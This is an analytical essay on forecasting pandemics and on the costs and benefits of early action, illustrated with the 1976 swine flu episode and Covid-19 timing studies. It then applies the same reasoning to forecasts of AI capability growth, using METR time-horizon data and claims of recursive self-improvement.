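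Kilbourne's own dates were also weak evidence, because three events give only two gaps. If new influenza types arrived at random with a 10 percent chance each year, two successive gaps would differ in length by a year or less about one time in seven.

The second theory held that influenza viruses had a limited number of forms and that each returned once enough people without immunity had been born. Its supporters thought that the 1957 virus resembled the 1889 virus and the 1968 virus resembled the 1898 one, which makes a cycle of about seventy years. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, two doctors used this reasoning in 1973 to forecast that a swine-type virus would return between 1985 and 1991.

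The evidence came from antibodies in the blood of old people, which can reveal what infected them when they were young. The evidence for the 1968 virus was good. Most people over 85 already had antibodies to it before that pandemic, and the oldest died much less often than expected. For the 1957 virus, three laboratories found antibodies in old people, but three others found no pattern by age, and people over 75 had no obvious protection. Dowdle suspects that the matching of viruses to dates was partly an accident. Researchers had matched the 1957 virus to the 1890 pandemic before they tested for the 1968 virus, so they had to find another date for the later one. The 1968 virus is the better match for 1890, which leaves one natural return of a virus in more than a century.

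One theory put the next pandemic in 1979 and the other in 1985 at the earliest, but experts regarded the 1976 virus at Fort Dix as close enough to both. A government memorandum of 18 March included the claim that pandemics occurred about every ten years. In January, while the recruits at Fort Dix were falling ill, scientists meeting at Rougemont in Switzerland had already questioned the regular cycle.

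The second theory contains a sensible idea, that an old virus may slowly become more likely to return as people with immunity die and a larger share of the population can catch it. Dowdle notes that nobody born since 1968 is immune to the 1957 type. But a yearly chance that rises over decades doesn't give a date for the virus's return.

In April and May 1976, researchers outside the government questioned 15 scientists and epidemiologists using the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, learn what the group thinks, and then revise their answers. The panel put the chance of further swine influenza outbreaks at one in ten. It thought an epidemic, if one came, would be more like those of 1957 or 1968 than that of 1918. The estimate seems not to have reached the White House, since Cooper told President Ford in July that the probability was unknown.

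By April, according to Dowdle, the Fort Dix outbreak was beginning to look like an isolated event. The virus had passed between recruits, but influenza spreads about twice as easily in barracks as in ordinary towns. A virus can have a reproduction number above 1 in a camp and below 1 everywhere else, so an outbreak can grow exponentially in the camp for a few weeks without starting an epidemic outside it.

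In 1977, an influenza virus identical to a laboratory strain from 1950 or 1951 spread around the world. Dowdle thinks people probably released it through negligence. Nobody could have predicted its start from a table of past pandemics.

### How often pandemics start

Since 2020 researchers have tried to estimate how often epidemics occur instead of looking for cycles. Marani, Katul and colleagues collected records of 476 epidemics since 1600 for *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021). They measured intensity as deaths per year divided by world population, so that they could compare a plague of 1650 with the influenza of 1918. To estimate how intensity varies, they used epidemics up to 1945, before modern vaccines and treatments could change the outcome.

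Among the most intense epidemics, one ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. The number of epidemics starting each year varied ninefold over the centuries, so Marani and colleagues let that number change and kept the distribution of intensities fixed. They estimate that the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was about 1 in 91 at the time and is 1 in 400 today.

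The 1 in 400 estimate is based on 32 million deaths, but the death toll is disputed. On the same curve, Spreeuwenberg's 17.4 million would give a return period of roughly 260 years, and Johnson and Mueller's 50 million about 550. These differences are much larger than the published margin of error, 332 to 489 years.

The researchers give two estimates of how often an epidemic like Covid-19 should recur. Based on the actual death rate up to mid-2021, it should recur every 59 years. If governments had done nothing, deaths might have been eight times as high, and an epidemic that intense should recur every 209 years. The researchers use the 209-year estimate to calculate a 38 percent chance of experiencing one in a 100-year lifetime. The 59-year estimate would give 82 percent.

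Duke-NUS's press summary, *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, mixed figures for two different events. It gave a 2 percent yearly chance, which is close to the 59-year figure, and then said that someone born in 2000 would have had a 38 percent chance of living through such a pandemic by now. In the original paper, 38 percent is the chance of the rarer event over a century.

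Madhav and colleagues used a computer model to simulate 100,000 versions of "next year", each with its own outbreaks, travel and medical response. They conclude that a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 has a yearly chance of 2 to 3 percent, or 18 to 26 percent over ten years. The Global Burden of Disease forecast *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* cites the same yearly range.

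That headline depends on which death count is used. Covid-19 had 6.5 million reported deaths by the end of 2022, but in the model a 2 to 3 percent chance corresponds to roughly 21 to 35 million deaths. Part of the gap comes from unreported deaths, which the model includes. Madhav and colleagues estimate that Covid-19 directly caused 11 to 12 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. In the model, a pandemic that kills at least 10 million people has a 4.2 percent chance of occurring in a given year and a 35 percent chance in a decade.

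The model's return period for a repeat of 1918 varies widely with the estimated death toll. If the influenza killed 17.4 million people, or just under 1 percent of humanity, a pandemic that kills the same share today has a return period of a little over a hundred years. If it killed 50 million, the return period is about a thousand years. Madhav and colleagues allow for modern medicine and Marani and colleagues do not, so their results do not measure quite the same thing. Madhav and colleagues also leave out laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks and unknown viruses, and they regard their results as a lower bound.

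The season in which a pandemic starts may be easier to predict than the year. Fox, Miller and Meyers (2017), in *Seasonality in risk of pandemic influenza emergence*, point out that all six influenza pandemics since 1889 emerged in the Northern Hemisphere just after the influenza season. They think that ordinary influenza leaves people with a brief immunity that keeps new viruses from spreading. But the pattern depends on the starting dates being right. If the virus of 1918 was already killing New Yorkers in February, that pandemic began during the season. A new influenza is also easier to notice once the ordinary one has gone.

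The virologist George Fu Gao says in the interview *Will the next pandemic be caused by coronavirus again?* that the next pandemic will definitely come, perhaps tomorrow and perhaps decades from now. That is true of any event whose yearly chance stays above zero, whether the chance is 1 in 400 or 1 in 25, so a government cannot use it to judge how worried to be.

It is harder to tell whether the yearly chance of a pandemic is rising, but if it is, the growth could be exponential. Madhav and colleagues cite research that found outbreaks of some dangerous animal viruses in humans increasing exponentially. Suppose the chance of a pandemic is 2 percent now and grows by 5 percent of itself each year. That growth raises the chance of at least one pandemic over ten years only from 18 to 22 percent, but over 25 years it raises the chance from 40 to 62 percent. People who extend such a trend by intuition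 may well guess too low.

The trend is uncertain, however. Better laboratories detect outbreaks that earlier laboratories missed, which can make a steady rate look like a rising one. In Marani and colleagues' data, the chance of an extreme epidemic has fallen to about a quarter of its level in 1918. Their warning that this chance could triple in the coming decades is based on separate studies of newly emerging diseases, most of which caused only small outbreaks.

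## When to act, prepare or wait

Early action saves a great deal if an epidemic is coming and wastes money and effort if it is not. Weather forecasters face the same problem when they decide whether to issue a storm warning. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) explains it with Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, running to help the boy costs $60. If they stay at home and a wolf comes, they lose three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10 percent. Roulston and Smith point out that as many as nine in ten of his warnings might then be false alarms.

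The villagers can only run out now or lose the sheep. A government can also wait until detection, the point at which its data confirm that a disease is spreading, and act then. Early action therefore saves only the difference between the two, and it is worth taking when

p × B > C

Here p is the chance that the process is under way, or will start during the period the action covers. B is the loss avoided by acting now instead of at detection. C is the loss caused by acting now, which the government incurs whether or not the threat is real. B and C must be in the same unit, so someone has to decide what a death or a month of closed schools is worth.

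### One loss at two probabilities

Schonger and Sele described to their students an outbreak of 974 cases that grows by 26 percent a day, or by 9 percent a day with measures. Suppose detection comes after 30 days of growth, each case costs $10,000, and a year of measures costs $1 billion. By day 30 the measures would have prevented about 986,000 cases, so B is $9.86 billion. The median student who saw growth rates thought the measures would prevent 8,600 cases, which would make B only $86 million.

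| | p | p × B, students' guess | p × B, correct growth | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak almost certainly growing | 95% | $82 million | $9.4 billion | $1 billion |
| Outbreak with a 2% chance of starting this year | 2% | $1.7 million | $197 million | $1 billion |

Correcting the students' error multiplies B by 115 in both rows and leaves p unchanged. For the growing outbreak, this changes the decision from waiting to acting. For the outbreak that may never start, the expected saving is still only a fifth of the cost. With p at 2 percent, the measures would be worth taking only if they cost less than $197 million or if B were above $50 billion.

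The chance and the cost must also cover the same period. If $1 billion paid for only 30 days of measures, the relevant chance would be about 0.17 percent and the expected saving about $16 million.

### What a delay costs

If action is delayed by one doubling time, it begins with twice as many cases. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled every three days on average before governments imposed strong measures. At that rate, cases rise fivefold in a week.

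Deaths rise less steeply with delay. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, fitted a model to English data on deaths, hospital patients and antibodies. They estimated 48,600 first-wave deaths with the lockdown on 23 March 2020, as happened, 25,600 with a lockdown a week earlier, and 132,800 with one a week later. By these estimates, the first week's delay multiplied deaths by 1.9, and a second would have multiplied them by 2.7. Government advice on social distancing had probably begun to slow the epidemic from 16 March, and infections in care homes kept rising during the lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* gives a figure of about 23,000 avoidable deaths, which is probably based on the same evidence because it matches the gap between Knock and colleagues' first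 two estimates.

Delay can also make the measures cost more. In the simulation in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, acting a week earlier in England cut confirmed cases by 74 percent and shortened the full lockdown from 69 days to 35. If so, a government that waits to spare the economy may end up closing it for longer. *Costs and benefits of early response in the Ebola virus disease outbreak* is less useful on this point. It estimates that acting four weeks earlier in Sierra Leone would have halved both health losses and costs, but $201 million of the $203 million saved was lost productivity, mostly from deaths. That money belongs in B because it is a loss caused by the disease, not a cost of the response.

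The doubling rule applies to cases at the moment action begins, but it cannot apply indefinitely to total deaths, because epidemics run out of people to infect. If 40 percent of a city's people have already caught a virus that would eventually infect 73 percent, total infections cannot double again.

A short delay at the very beginning also makes little difference. *Mitigation Strategies for Pandemic Influenza A* (Hollingsworth, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2011) modelled an influenza epidemic that begins with one infected person in a population of 58 million. To hold cases to a quarter of the population until a vaccine arrived after six months, measures had to cut transmission by 32 percent if they started at once, 37 percent if they started in week six, and 49 percent if they started in week seven. At the model's growth rate, only about 0.2 percent of people have caught the virus by week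 five, but about 11 percent have by week seven. Officials can take advantage of the early weeks only if they know which week it is. If they dated the start of the epidemic two weeks too late, they would think they were in week five when they were already in week seven.

A very early closure that cannot last may achieve little. Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2021), in *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, found that a single short closure at the first sign of transmission mostly postpones the epidemic, since almost everyone is still susceptible when the closure ends. In the model in *Optimal intervention strategies for minimizing total incidence during an epidemic* (2022), 76 percent of people are eventually infected with a well-timed 20-day lockdown. Adding a week of restrictions before that lockdown raises the figure to about 91 percent, because more people are still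 susceptible when the restrictions end.

Both results hold only if no vaccine or treatment is coming. If one is on its way, Di Lauro and colleagues advise acting early to delay infections until it arrives. *Counting the costs of COVID-19* (2020) argues that it is irrational to give the possibility of a vaccine or treatment no value merely because it is uncertain. England's vaccination programme began in December 2020, which supports the argument in this case.

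### What waiting can teach

Waiting has value because an outbreak may die out and later data allow better estimates. *Control fast or control smart* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2018) measured that value in simulations of a livestock disease spreading among 1,000 farms. Vaccinating a farm cost 80 percent as much as losing one to the disease, and the average cost was lowest when vaccination began on day 40. Either reason for waiting alone justified a delay of about four weeks. The best day was day 30 if officials already knew the reproduction number, and day 28 if the analysis counted only outbreaks that lasted at least 50 days.

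However, their disease spread slowly. Each infected farm infected 1.5 others over about ten days, so cases doubled every two weeks, or fewer than three times in 40 days. At the pace of Covid-19 in March 2020, cases would double more than thirteen times in 40 days, growing about ten-thousandfold. Di Lauro and colleagues conclude that in such an epidemic there is effectively no time to learn about the disease before the first decision. Learning has to happen before growth starts or after strong measures have brought it under control.

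### Preparation and triggers

A government can do much to prepare for quick action without committing itself to act. Fineberg, interviewed for the Bulletin of the World Health Organization's *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), gave the vaccine for the 2009 pandemic as an example. Governments could develop it before deciding whether to use it or who should get it first. In the meantime they would learn from the southern hemisphere's winter and from vaccine trials.

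To see what such preparation is worth, suppose the government in the earlier example spends $50 million on planning the measures and on closer surveillance, and adopts a trigger that lets it start them on day 15 of an outbreak instead of day 30. There are about 31,000 cases by day 15 and, with the slower growth, about 114,000 by day 30. The table gives the expected cost of cases and measures up to day 30.

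| | Outbreak 95% likely | Outbreak 2% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until day 30 | $9.5 billion | $200 million |
| Act now | $1.1 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Prepare, and act on day 15 if the outbreak comes | $2.1 billion | $93 million |

Acting now is best when the outbreak is almost certainly growing, and preparing is best when growth is unlikely. With these numbers, preparing beats simply waiting once p is above 0.6 percent, and acting now beats preparing only above 47 percent. If preparing were not an option, acting now would be worthwhile from 10 percent. Preparing raises that threshold because it makes a later start less damaging. The table somewhat understates the benefit of acting now because it stops at day 30, when the outbreak is nine times as large under the trigger as under immediate action and is still growing.

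A trigger also has political uses. In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer could have made the trigger automatic if he feared that a hostile budget office or an election-year White House would block a second decision. They add that action is easier when the threat is visible, and they doubt that Congress would have protected the vaccine manufacturers quickly without the deaths in Philadelphia.

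A trigger is useless if the planned action then fails. Sencer's plan ran into trouble over doses, speed and insurance. A senior health official told Neustadt and Fineberg that the planners had needed "a day around the table brainstorming Murphy's Law".

### Setting a trigger when reports run late

A trigger for action has to allow for cases that have already occurred but have not yet been counted. Pellis and colleagues found that the average time between infection and hospital admission was at least nine days in most places. In Britain and Italy, daily confirmed cases kept growing at the same rate for about nine days after the first national measure. With a three-day doubling time, daily cases rise eightfold in nine days.

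Suppose hospitals can admit at most 4,000 new patients a day. To stay under that limit, a government must act by the time daily admissions reach 500. If ministers review the figures only once a week, admissions may pass that trigger just after a meeting, which extends the delay to as much as 16 days. Admissions can rise fortyfold in that time, so the trigger has to drop to 100. Both triggers assume that the measures stop growth completely, so a cautious government would choose lower ones.

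Underestimating the speed of growth makes the trigger too high. In mid-March 2020 the consensus of SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group, was that cases doubled every five or six days. At five and a half days, admissions grow only threefold in nine days, so a planner would have set the trigger at about 1,290 admissions a day. With the true doubling time of about three days, admissions would have reached about 10,300 a day after nine days. The advisers had based their estimate on the most prominent early studies, which used data mainly from China, rather than on intuition. On 20 March, Pellis and colleagues and a separate team from the public health agency each showed SAGE's modelling group a doubling time of about three days. The advisers quickly revised their estimate, and the government closed pubs and restaurants that day.

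When laboratories reach their testing capacity, the count of confirmed cases stops rising while the epidemic continues, so a trigger based on that count may never go off. Hospital admissions rise later but are harder to miss.

A government can also replace a fixed trigger with regular forecasts. In *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time*, Beregi and Parag (2025) simulated epidemics of Covid-19 and Ebola in which reports came late and missed many infections. An algorithm that projected the epidemic about two weeks ahead and chose the set of measures with the lowest cost did better than lockdowns triggered by a fixed number of daily cases, except when reports came extremely late. In most of the simulations, though, the algorithm was given the exact effect of each measure, which nobody knew in March 2020. A fixed trigger requires less information, and the public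 can check whether it has been reached.

Faster reporting helps either method. In the model in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, cutting the measurement delay from 14 days to 2 reduced total cases by 80 percent and allowed slightly milder measures on average. In the rule, quicker detection makes B smaller, so a government with good surveillance can wait more safely.

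### False alarms and later trust

So far C has covered only the present threat. A false alarm may also make people ignore the next warning. If F is the expected loss from that, acting now is worthwhile when

p × B > C + (1 − p) × F

With F at $1 billion, the extra term adds $50 million to the cost of acting when the threat is 95 percent likely and $980 million when it is 2 percent likely. Lost trust is therefore mainly an argument against full action on unlikely threats.

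The evidence on the size of F is mixed. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, concludes that people who understand why a single false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning. Repeated false alarms can make people slower to respond. In Carnation, where a siren had gone off wrongly many times, a resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again she would wait and check whether the danger was real.

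The 2009 influenza pandemic offers a test on a national scale, although it was a mild pandemic and not strictly a false alarm. *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France* reports that vaccination against seasonal influenza rose slightly in 2009 in five of eight at-risk groups. The trend reversed the next winter in most of them, which the paper attributes partly to controversy over the mass vaccination campaign. In Switzerland, *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* describes a "crisis of public trust" in the institutions that managed the pandemic. But some people were distrustful before anyone could know how mild the pandemic would be. *Who is sceptical about emerging public health threats?* reports that more than two thirds of people in British surveys early in the pandemic thought the media were exaggerating, and those who did were less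 willing to be vaccinated.

Missed alarms damage trust too. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* compares volcanic crises and finds that the 1976–77 evacuation at La Soufrière in the Caribbean was later judged justified, even though no eruption followed. Failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Whakaari in New Zealand brought lasting criticism. A full account would therefore also include lost trust among the harms of waiting.

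If people stop responding after false alarms, a forecaster may do better to warn less often. Roulston and Smith calculated the best probability threshold for issuing warnings, assuming that the share of people who comply equals that threshold. A forecaster who warns at 30 percent, for example, would persuade 30 percent of people. When acting costs very little compared with the potential loss, the best threshold is 58 percent, close to the 60 percent that Britain's weather service used for early warnings. For rare events and impatient users, however, raising the threshold saved less than 5 percent of expected costs, and Roulston and Smith admit that nobody knows much about how compliance depends on false alarms.

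Stating the probability may protect trust better than staying silent. In *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, Bolton and Katok (2018) cite earlier studies in which people given probabilities made better decisions than people given only a best guess, though still not the best possible ones. The public also has to judge such warnings fairly. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers call the boy an alarmist because no wolf came. But his estimate is good if a wolf appears about once in twenty warnings, and two mornings without a wolf are too few to tell.

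Fineberg thinks the CDC lost credibility after 1976 partly because it kept pursuing its plan as months passed without new cases. A published trigger would have let the agency stand down without appearing to have been wrong.

### Does naming a bias refute an opponent?

Opponents of early action may be right to wait even if, as its advocates sometimes say, they suffer from exponential growth bias. When Alexander suggested stockpiling the vaccine in March 1976, he was unsure whether the virus would spread outside Fort Dix. Telling him that people underestimate exponential growth would not have addressed that doubt.

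Exponential growth bias is relevant when someone's only reason for waiting is a low intuitive forecast. Evidence of the bias weakens that reason, but it doesn't provide the correct forecast, which may also be low if the epidemic is about to level off. Asking the person for a doubling time, a value of p and a cost, then doing the calculation, is more useful. If their arithmetic is sound, the disagreement is about the numbers they used, and calling it a bias won't help settle it.

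The absence of a disaster doesn't prove that opponents of action gave good advice either. Fineberg points out that when a disaster is unlikely, the person who says the government is overreacting will usually turn out to be right. Advice not to insure a house would likewise save most owners money in most years, but it is still bad advice.

### Irreversible harm at a low probability

Waiting for proof is dangerous if the proof would be an irreversible catastrophe. The rule accounts for this because the chance needed to justify action is C/B, the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent, which shrinks as the loss grows. If B is a trillion dollars, a one in a thousand chance is enough to justify spending a billion. Irreversibility also makes B larger than a simple count of the harm, since a death cannot be reversed and a postponed infection may become preventable.

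The risk of exponential growth is often a better reason to prepare early than to take full action early, because preparation can avoid much of the loss at a small part of the cost. The exception is a process so fast, or so hard to observe, that the damage would be done before any trigger for action was reached. Full action would then have to come before detection to prevent the damage. But it can also do irreversible harm, as it did to the people who died after the 1976 vaccination.

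An advocate also needs a numerical estimate of p. Fineberg notes that experts call an event "possible" whether its chance is one in ten or one in a million. In the earlier example, where B is $9.86 billion, the expected saving is $986 million at one in ten and $9,860 at one in a million. The first nearly covers the $1 billion cost of the measures, and the second is less than the assumed cost of one case.

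## The same argument applied to artificial intelligence

Writers who want earlier action on artificial intelligence (AI) often compare its progress with the first weeks of an epidemic. They usually choose Covid-19, which their readers lived through, rather than the 1918 influenza.

The blog essay *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* compares AI to the early spread of Covid-19, a comparison it credits to the philosopher Will MacAskill. He is a founder of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good. Early in 2020, when nearly all cases were still in Wuhan, many effective altruists predicted that the virus would spread worldwide and infect millions. Mainstream news reports said it was too soon to worry about a few hundred cases outside China. According to the essay, the effective altruists were right because they looked at how fast cases were growing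 instead of how many there were. The blogger concludes that AI's modest abilities today are no reason to expect them to stay modest. The essay makes all three steps of the argument for early action, with Covid-19 in place of 1918: people expect growth to follow a straight line, this misled them in 2020, and the world "must wake up" to AI. It does not propose a policy.

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made the same comparison in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025). He recalls that politicians and journalists kept treating a pandemic as a remote possibility after the trend had made it obvious. He argues that people now notice AI's mistakes and wrongly conclude that it will never work at a human level. He forecast that models would be able to work on their own for eight hours by mid-2026, and that at least one would match human experts in many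 industries by the end of 2026.

Covid-19 is in one respect a better example for the argument than the 1918 pandemic, because anyone could extrapolate from the public case counts of early 2020. Philadelphia's health director made no numerical forecast before the city closed in 1918. But one successful extrapolation, chosen in hindsight, is weak evidence that the method works. Someone who kept extrapolating from the American counts of early March would have expected nearly five times the true number of cases by 8 April.

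Epidemiologists also knew why cases were multiplying and what would eventually stop them. AI progress depends on companies continuing to buy chips, find data and invent better methods, and nobody knows where the limit lies. According to the blog essay, the case for continued growth is weaker for AI than it was for Covid-19, but this is no reason to be confident that growth will stop.

The essay's forecast also depends heavily on the growth rate. The essay says that the length of task AI can do doubles every seven months, then rounds this to twice a year and concludes that the length will grow a millionfold in a decade. Doubling every seven months would instead multiply it by about 145,000.

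### Experiments on how people judge AI

*Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024) strengthens the argument by reporting experimental evidence that people underestimate AI in particular. The paper describes two experiments with several hundred Americans, according to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. It also reports that people resist unwelcome conclusions about AI even when these follow from a growth rate they predicted themselves.

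Meikle (2018) had already tested both ideas in six online studies for *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah. In one, 455 people estimated without a calculator how much a dollar would grow to in a bank account at one of six interest rates. At 10 percent, 61 percent guessed too low for year 20 and 79 percent for year 40. At 100 percent, more than nine in ten guessed too low for both years. Meikle measured errors in dollars, which necessarily grow with the correct answers, but the errors also grew as a share of the answer. At 10 percent interest the median error was 55 percent of the 20-year answer, and at 50 percent interest it was 99 percent.

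That study confirms exponential growth bias with money, but the evidence about AI is more mixed. In September 2017 Meikle asked 213 people when computers would be able to do each of 12 tasks, or whether they already could. For four tasks that computers had already done, such as beating a professional poker player, the median answers were between 2020 and 2030. People who had missed the news would answer this way even if they could project exponential growth correctly.

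A more direct test went against the hypothesis, because the public expected AI to progress faster than experts did. Meikle gave 388 people questions that AI experts had answered between 2009 and 2013. The experts' median date for an even chance of AI that could do most human jobs was 2045, and the public's was 2040. For a computer that could pass as human in an hour's typed conversation, the experts' median date was 2040 and the public's was 2030.

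The other three studies tested whether people reject conclusions they dislike. In one, 802 people chose how intelligent computers were compared with humans, or with chimpanzees, and how fast computers were improving. They then saw what their choices implied for 50 years later. If someone thought that humans were a thousand times more intelligent than computers and that computers were improving by 50 percent a year, the result was that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement with the result was 4.29 when the comparison was with humans and 4.54 when it was with chimpanzees, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Both averages are above the midpoint, so the typical participant leaned slightly towards accepting the result. A participant could also believe in 50 percent growth this year and, without contradiction,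 doubt that it would last for 50 years.

In another study, 639 people agreed less with statements about future AI that ended in harm, such as mass unemployment, than with neutral versions (3.66 against 4.16, or 0.39 standard deviations). This may reflect wishful thinking, but people could also expect capable machines and still doubt that they will cause mass unemployment. In the last study, 909 people judged forecasts that computers would take over, or help with, essentially all jobs. Agreement was 4.09 for the pleasant version and 3.48 for the unpleasant one. Agreement was also lower when growth was faster, but the slow forecast was for the year 4516 and the fast one for 2055, so people may have found the nearer date less believable. Meikle predicted that fast growth would make people resist bad news more, but found no such effect.

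The dissertation is therefore better evidence that people think wishfully about AI than that they fail to extrapolate its growth. Large errors about exponential growth are still easy to make. The University of Kansas article quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times makes more than 184 billion dollars. The correct amount is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

### How fast the measured trend is growing

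Most writers who call AI progress exponential rely on figures from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a human expert, runs a model on the tasks, and fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months, and that if the trend held, AI would carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade.

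*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives horizons of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is more than fourteen doublings in seven years, or about one every six months. By this measure, models reached Schrittwieser's eight-hour day earlier than he predicted. A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length.

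Growth also seems to have sped up. METR's revised estimates of January 2026 give a doubling time of about 4.3 months since 2023. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold before, and forecasts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in time horizon within two years. The table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and counts a month of work as 167 hours.

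| Doubling time | Horizon in February 2028 | Reaches a month of work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 130 hours | spring 2028 |
| 4.3 months | about 570 hours | June 2027 |
| 3.6 months (tenfold a year) | 1,200 hours | spring 2027 |

Even experts on these measurements have guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that the best model had a time horizon of about five hours when the researcher made forecasts for 2026. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, the researcher already thought the forecasts were much too conservative.

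These measurements are uncertain. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the central estimate. METR had timed human experts on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. If it overestimated every task by the same proportion, all the horizons would be too high but the doubling time would be right. If it overestimated long tasks more than short ones, the doubling time would be too short. METR also found that the trend changes somewhat with the mix of tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of them, so the set cannot show how much better the next model is.

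AI systems are also less useful than their test scores suggest. Maintainers of software projects rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard coding test, usually because the changes were of poor quality or broke the project's conventions. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* makes a similar criticism of GDPval, the second set of tests behind Schrittwieser's forecasts. OpenAI built GDPval from realistic tasks in many occupations. The article calls predicting automation from such benchmarks fundamentally flawed, and compares it to searching under a streetlight because the light is better there.

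Infections can be counted, so it is clear what it means for an epidemic to double. AI capability has no such natural unit. When the time horizon rose from five hours to twelve, it gained more hours than in all the years before. On a scale that adds one point for each doubling, the same increase is worth little more than one point, and progress looks steady rather than explosive. Whether AI is growing exponentially therefore depends partly on which scale tracks the effects people care about.

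### "All exponentials eventually become sigmoids"

A common reply to the epidemic comparison is that every exponential curve levels off. Scott Alexander's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) accepts this but argues that it doesn't help, because a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, need not flatten at the moment someone draws the graph.

Alexander gives three examples of forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would level off. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would stabilise, but they kept falling. Official energy forecasts kept predicting that solar power's growth would stall. In early 2026 a team at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School fitted several curves to METR's data and predicted a plateau, but the next model performed well above it. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic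 released stronger models on the day the Wharton paper appeared, and treats the episode as a case of "exponential blindness".

Alexander picked these examples because damped forecasts had failed in them. In his own example of airspeed, growth did level off, and the record has stood at about 3,500 kilometres per hour since ramjets reached their limit. The new models refuted the plateau that the Wharton team had predicted, but they did not rule out a later one, because early points on a logistic curve give almost no information about its limit.

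Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will bend is to understand what drives it. For anyone who cannot, he offers Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so it had lasted seven years. If the remaining time follows the distribution he assumes, the chance that the trend continues for at least x more years is

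7 / (7 + x)

The trend has a 7/9, or 78 percent, chance of lasting at least two more years, which leaves Alexander's 22 percent chance that it ends sooner. It has a 50 percent chance of lasting at least seven more.

The answer depends on the date from which the trend is counted. Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed, and METR's revised figures suggest that growth sped up after 2023. If the current rate has lasted only three years, the rule gives a 40 percent chance (2/5) that it will change within two more, in either direction. The rule is also a default for people who know nothing else, whereas people who study chip supply, data centres and spending know a good deal.

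A process that levels off can still be harmful. The 1918 influenza followed an S-shaped curve and killed tens of millions of people before the curve flattened. Anyone who dismisses a danger because its growth will level off needs a reason to think that it will do so below the dangerous level.

### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

Nobody disputes that the measured horizons have been growing, so the disagreement about them concerns speed. Much of the dispute in 2026 is about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, meaning that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next generation faster. If it has, the growth rate itself will rise, and forecasts that extend the past trend will be too low. If it has not, a person who expects it to begin this year makes a start error, however well they understand exponential growth.

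AI can help with research without accelerating progress, because each advance may be harder than the last. Suppose a doubling of AI's abilities makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next doubling requires twice as much research, it takes a third longer and progress slows. If it requires 1.2 times as much, it takes a fifth less time and progress accelerates. If it requires 1.5 times as much, progress continues at the same rate, even though AI is doing more and more of the work.

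This makes it easier to reconcile two statements Google DeepMind made in the autumn of 2026. In October the laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed an above-trend score by a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment in the organisation. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems now help design, tune and debug their successors, and that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

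AI could be a major factor in those gains even if the overall rate stayed the same. The October report used figures up to September, so the rate may have changed since. But four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of acceleration, because a company can split one generation of models into many versions. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) adds that Kavukcuoglu linked the method to the laboratory's stronger competitive position, which gives him a reason to emphasise it. He did not claim that the process runs without people.

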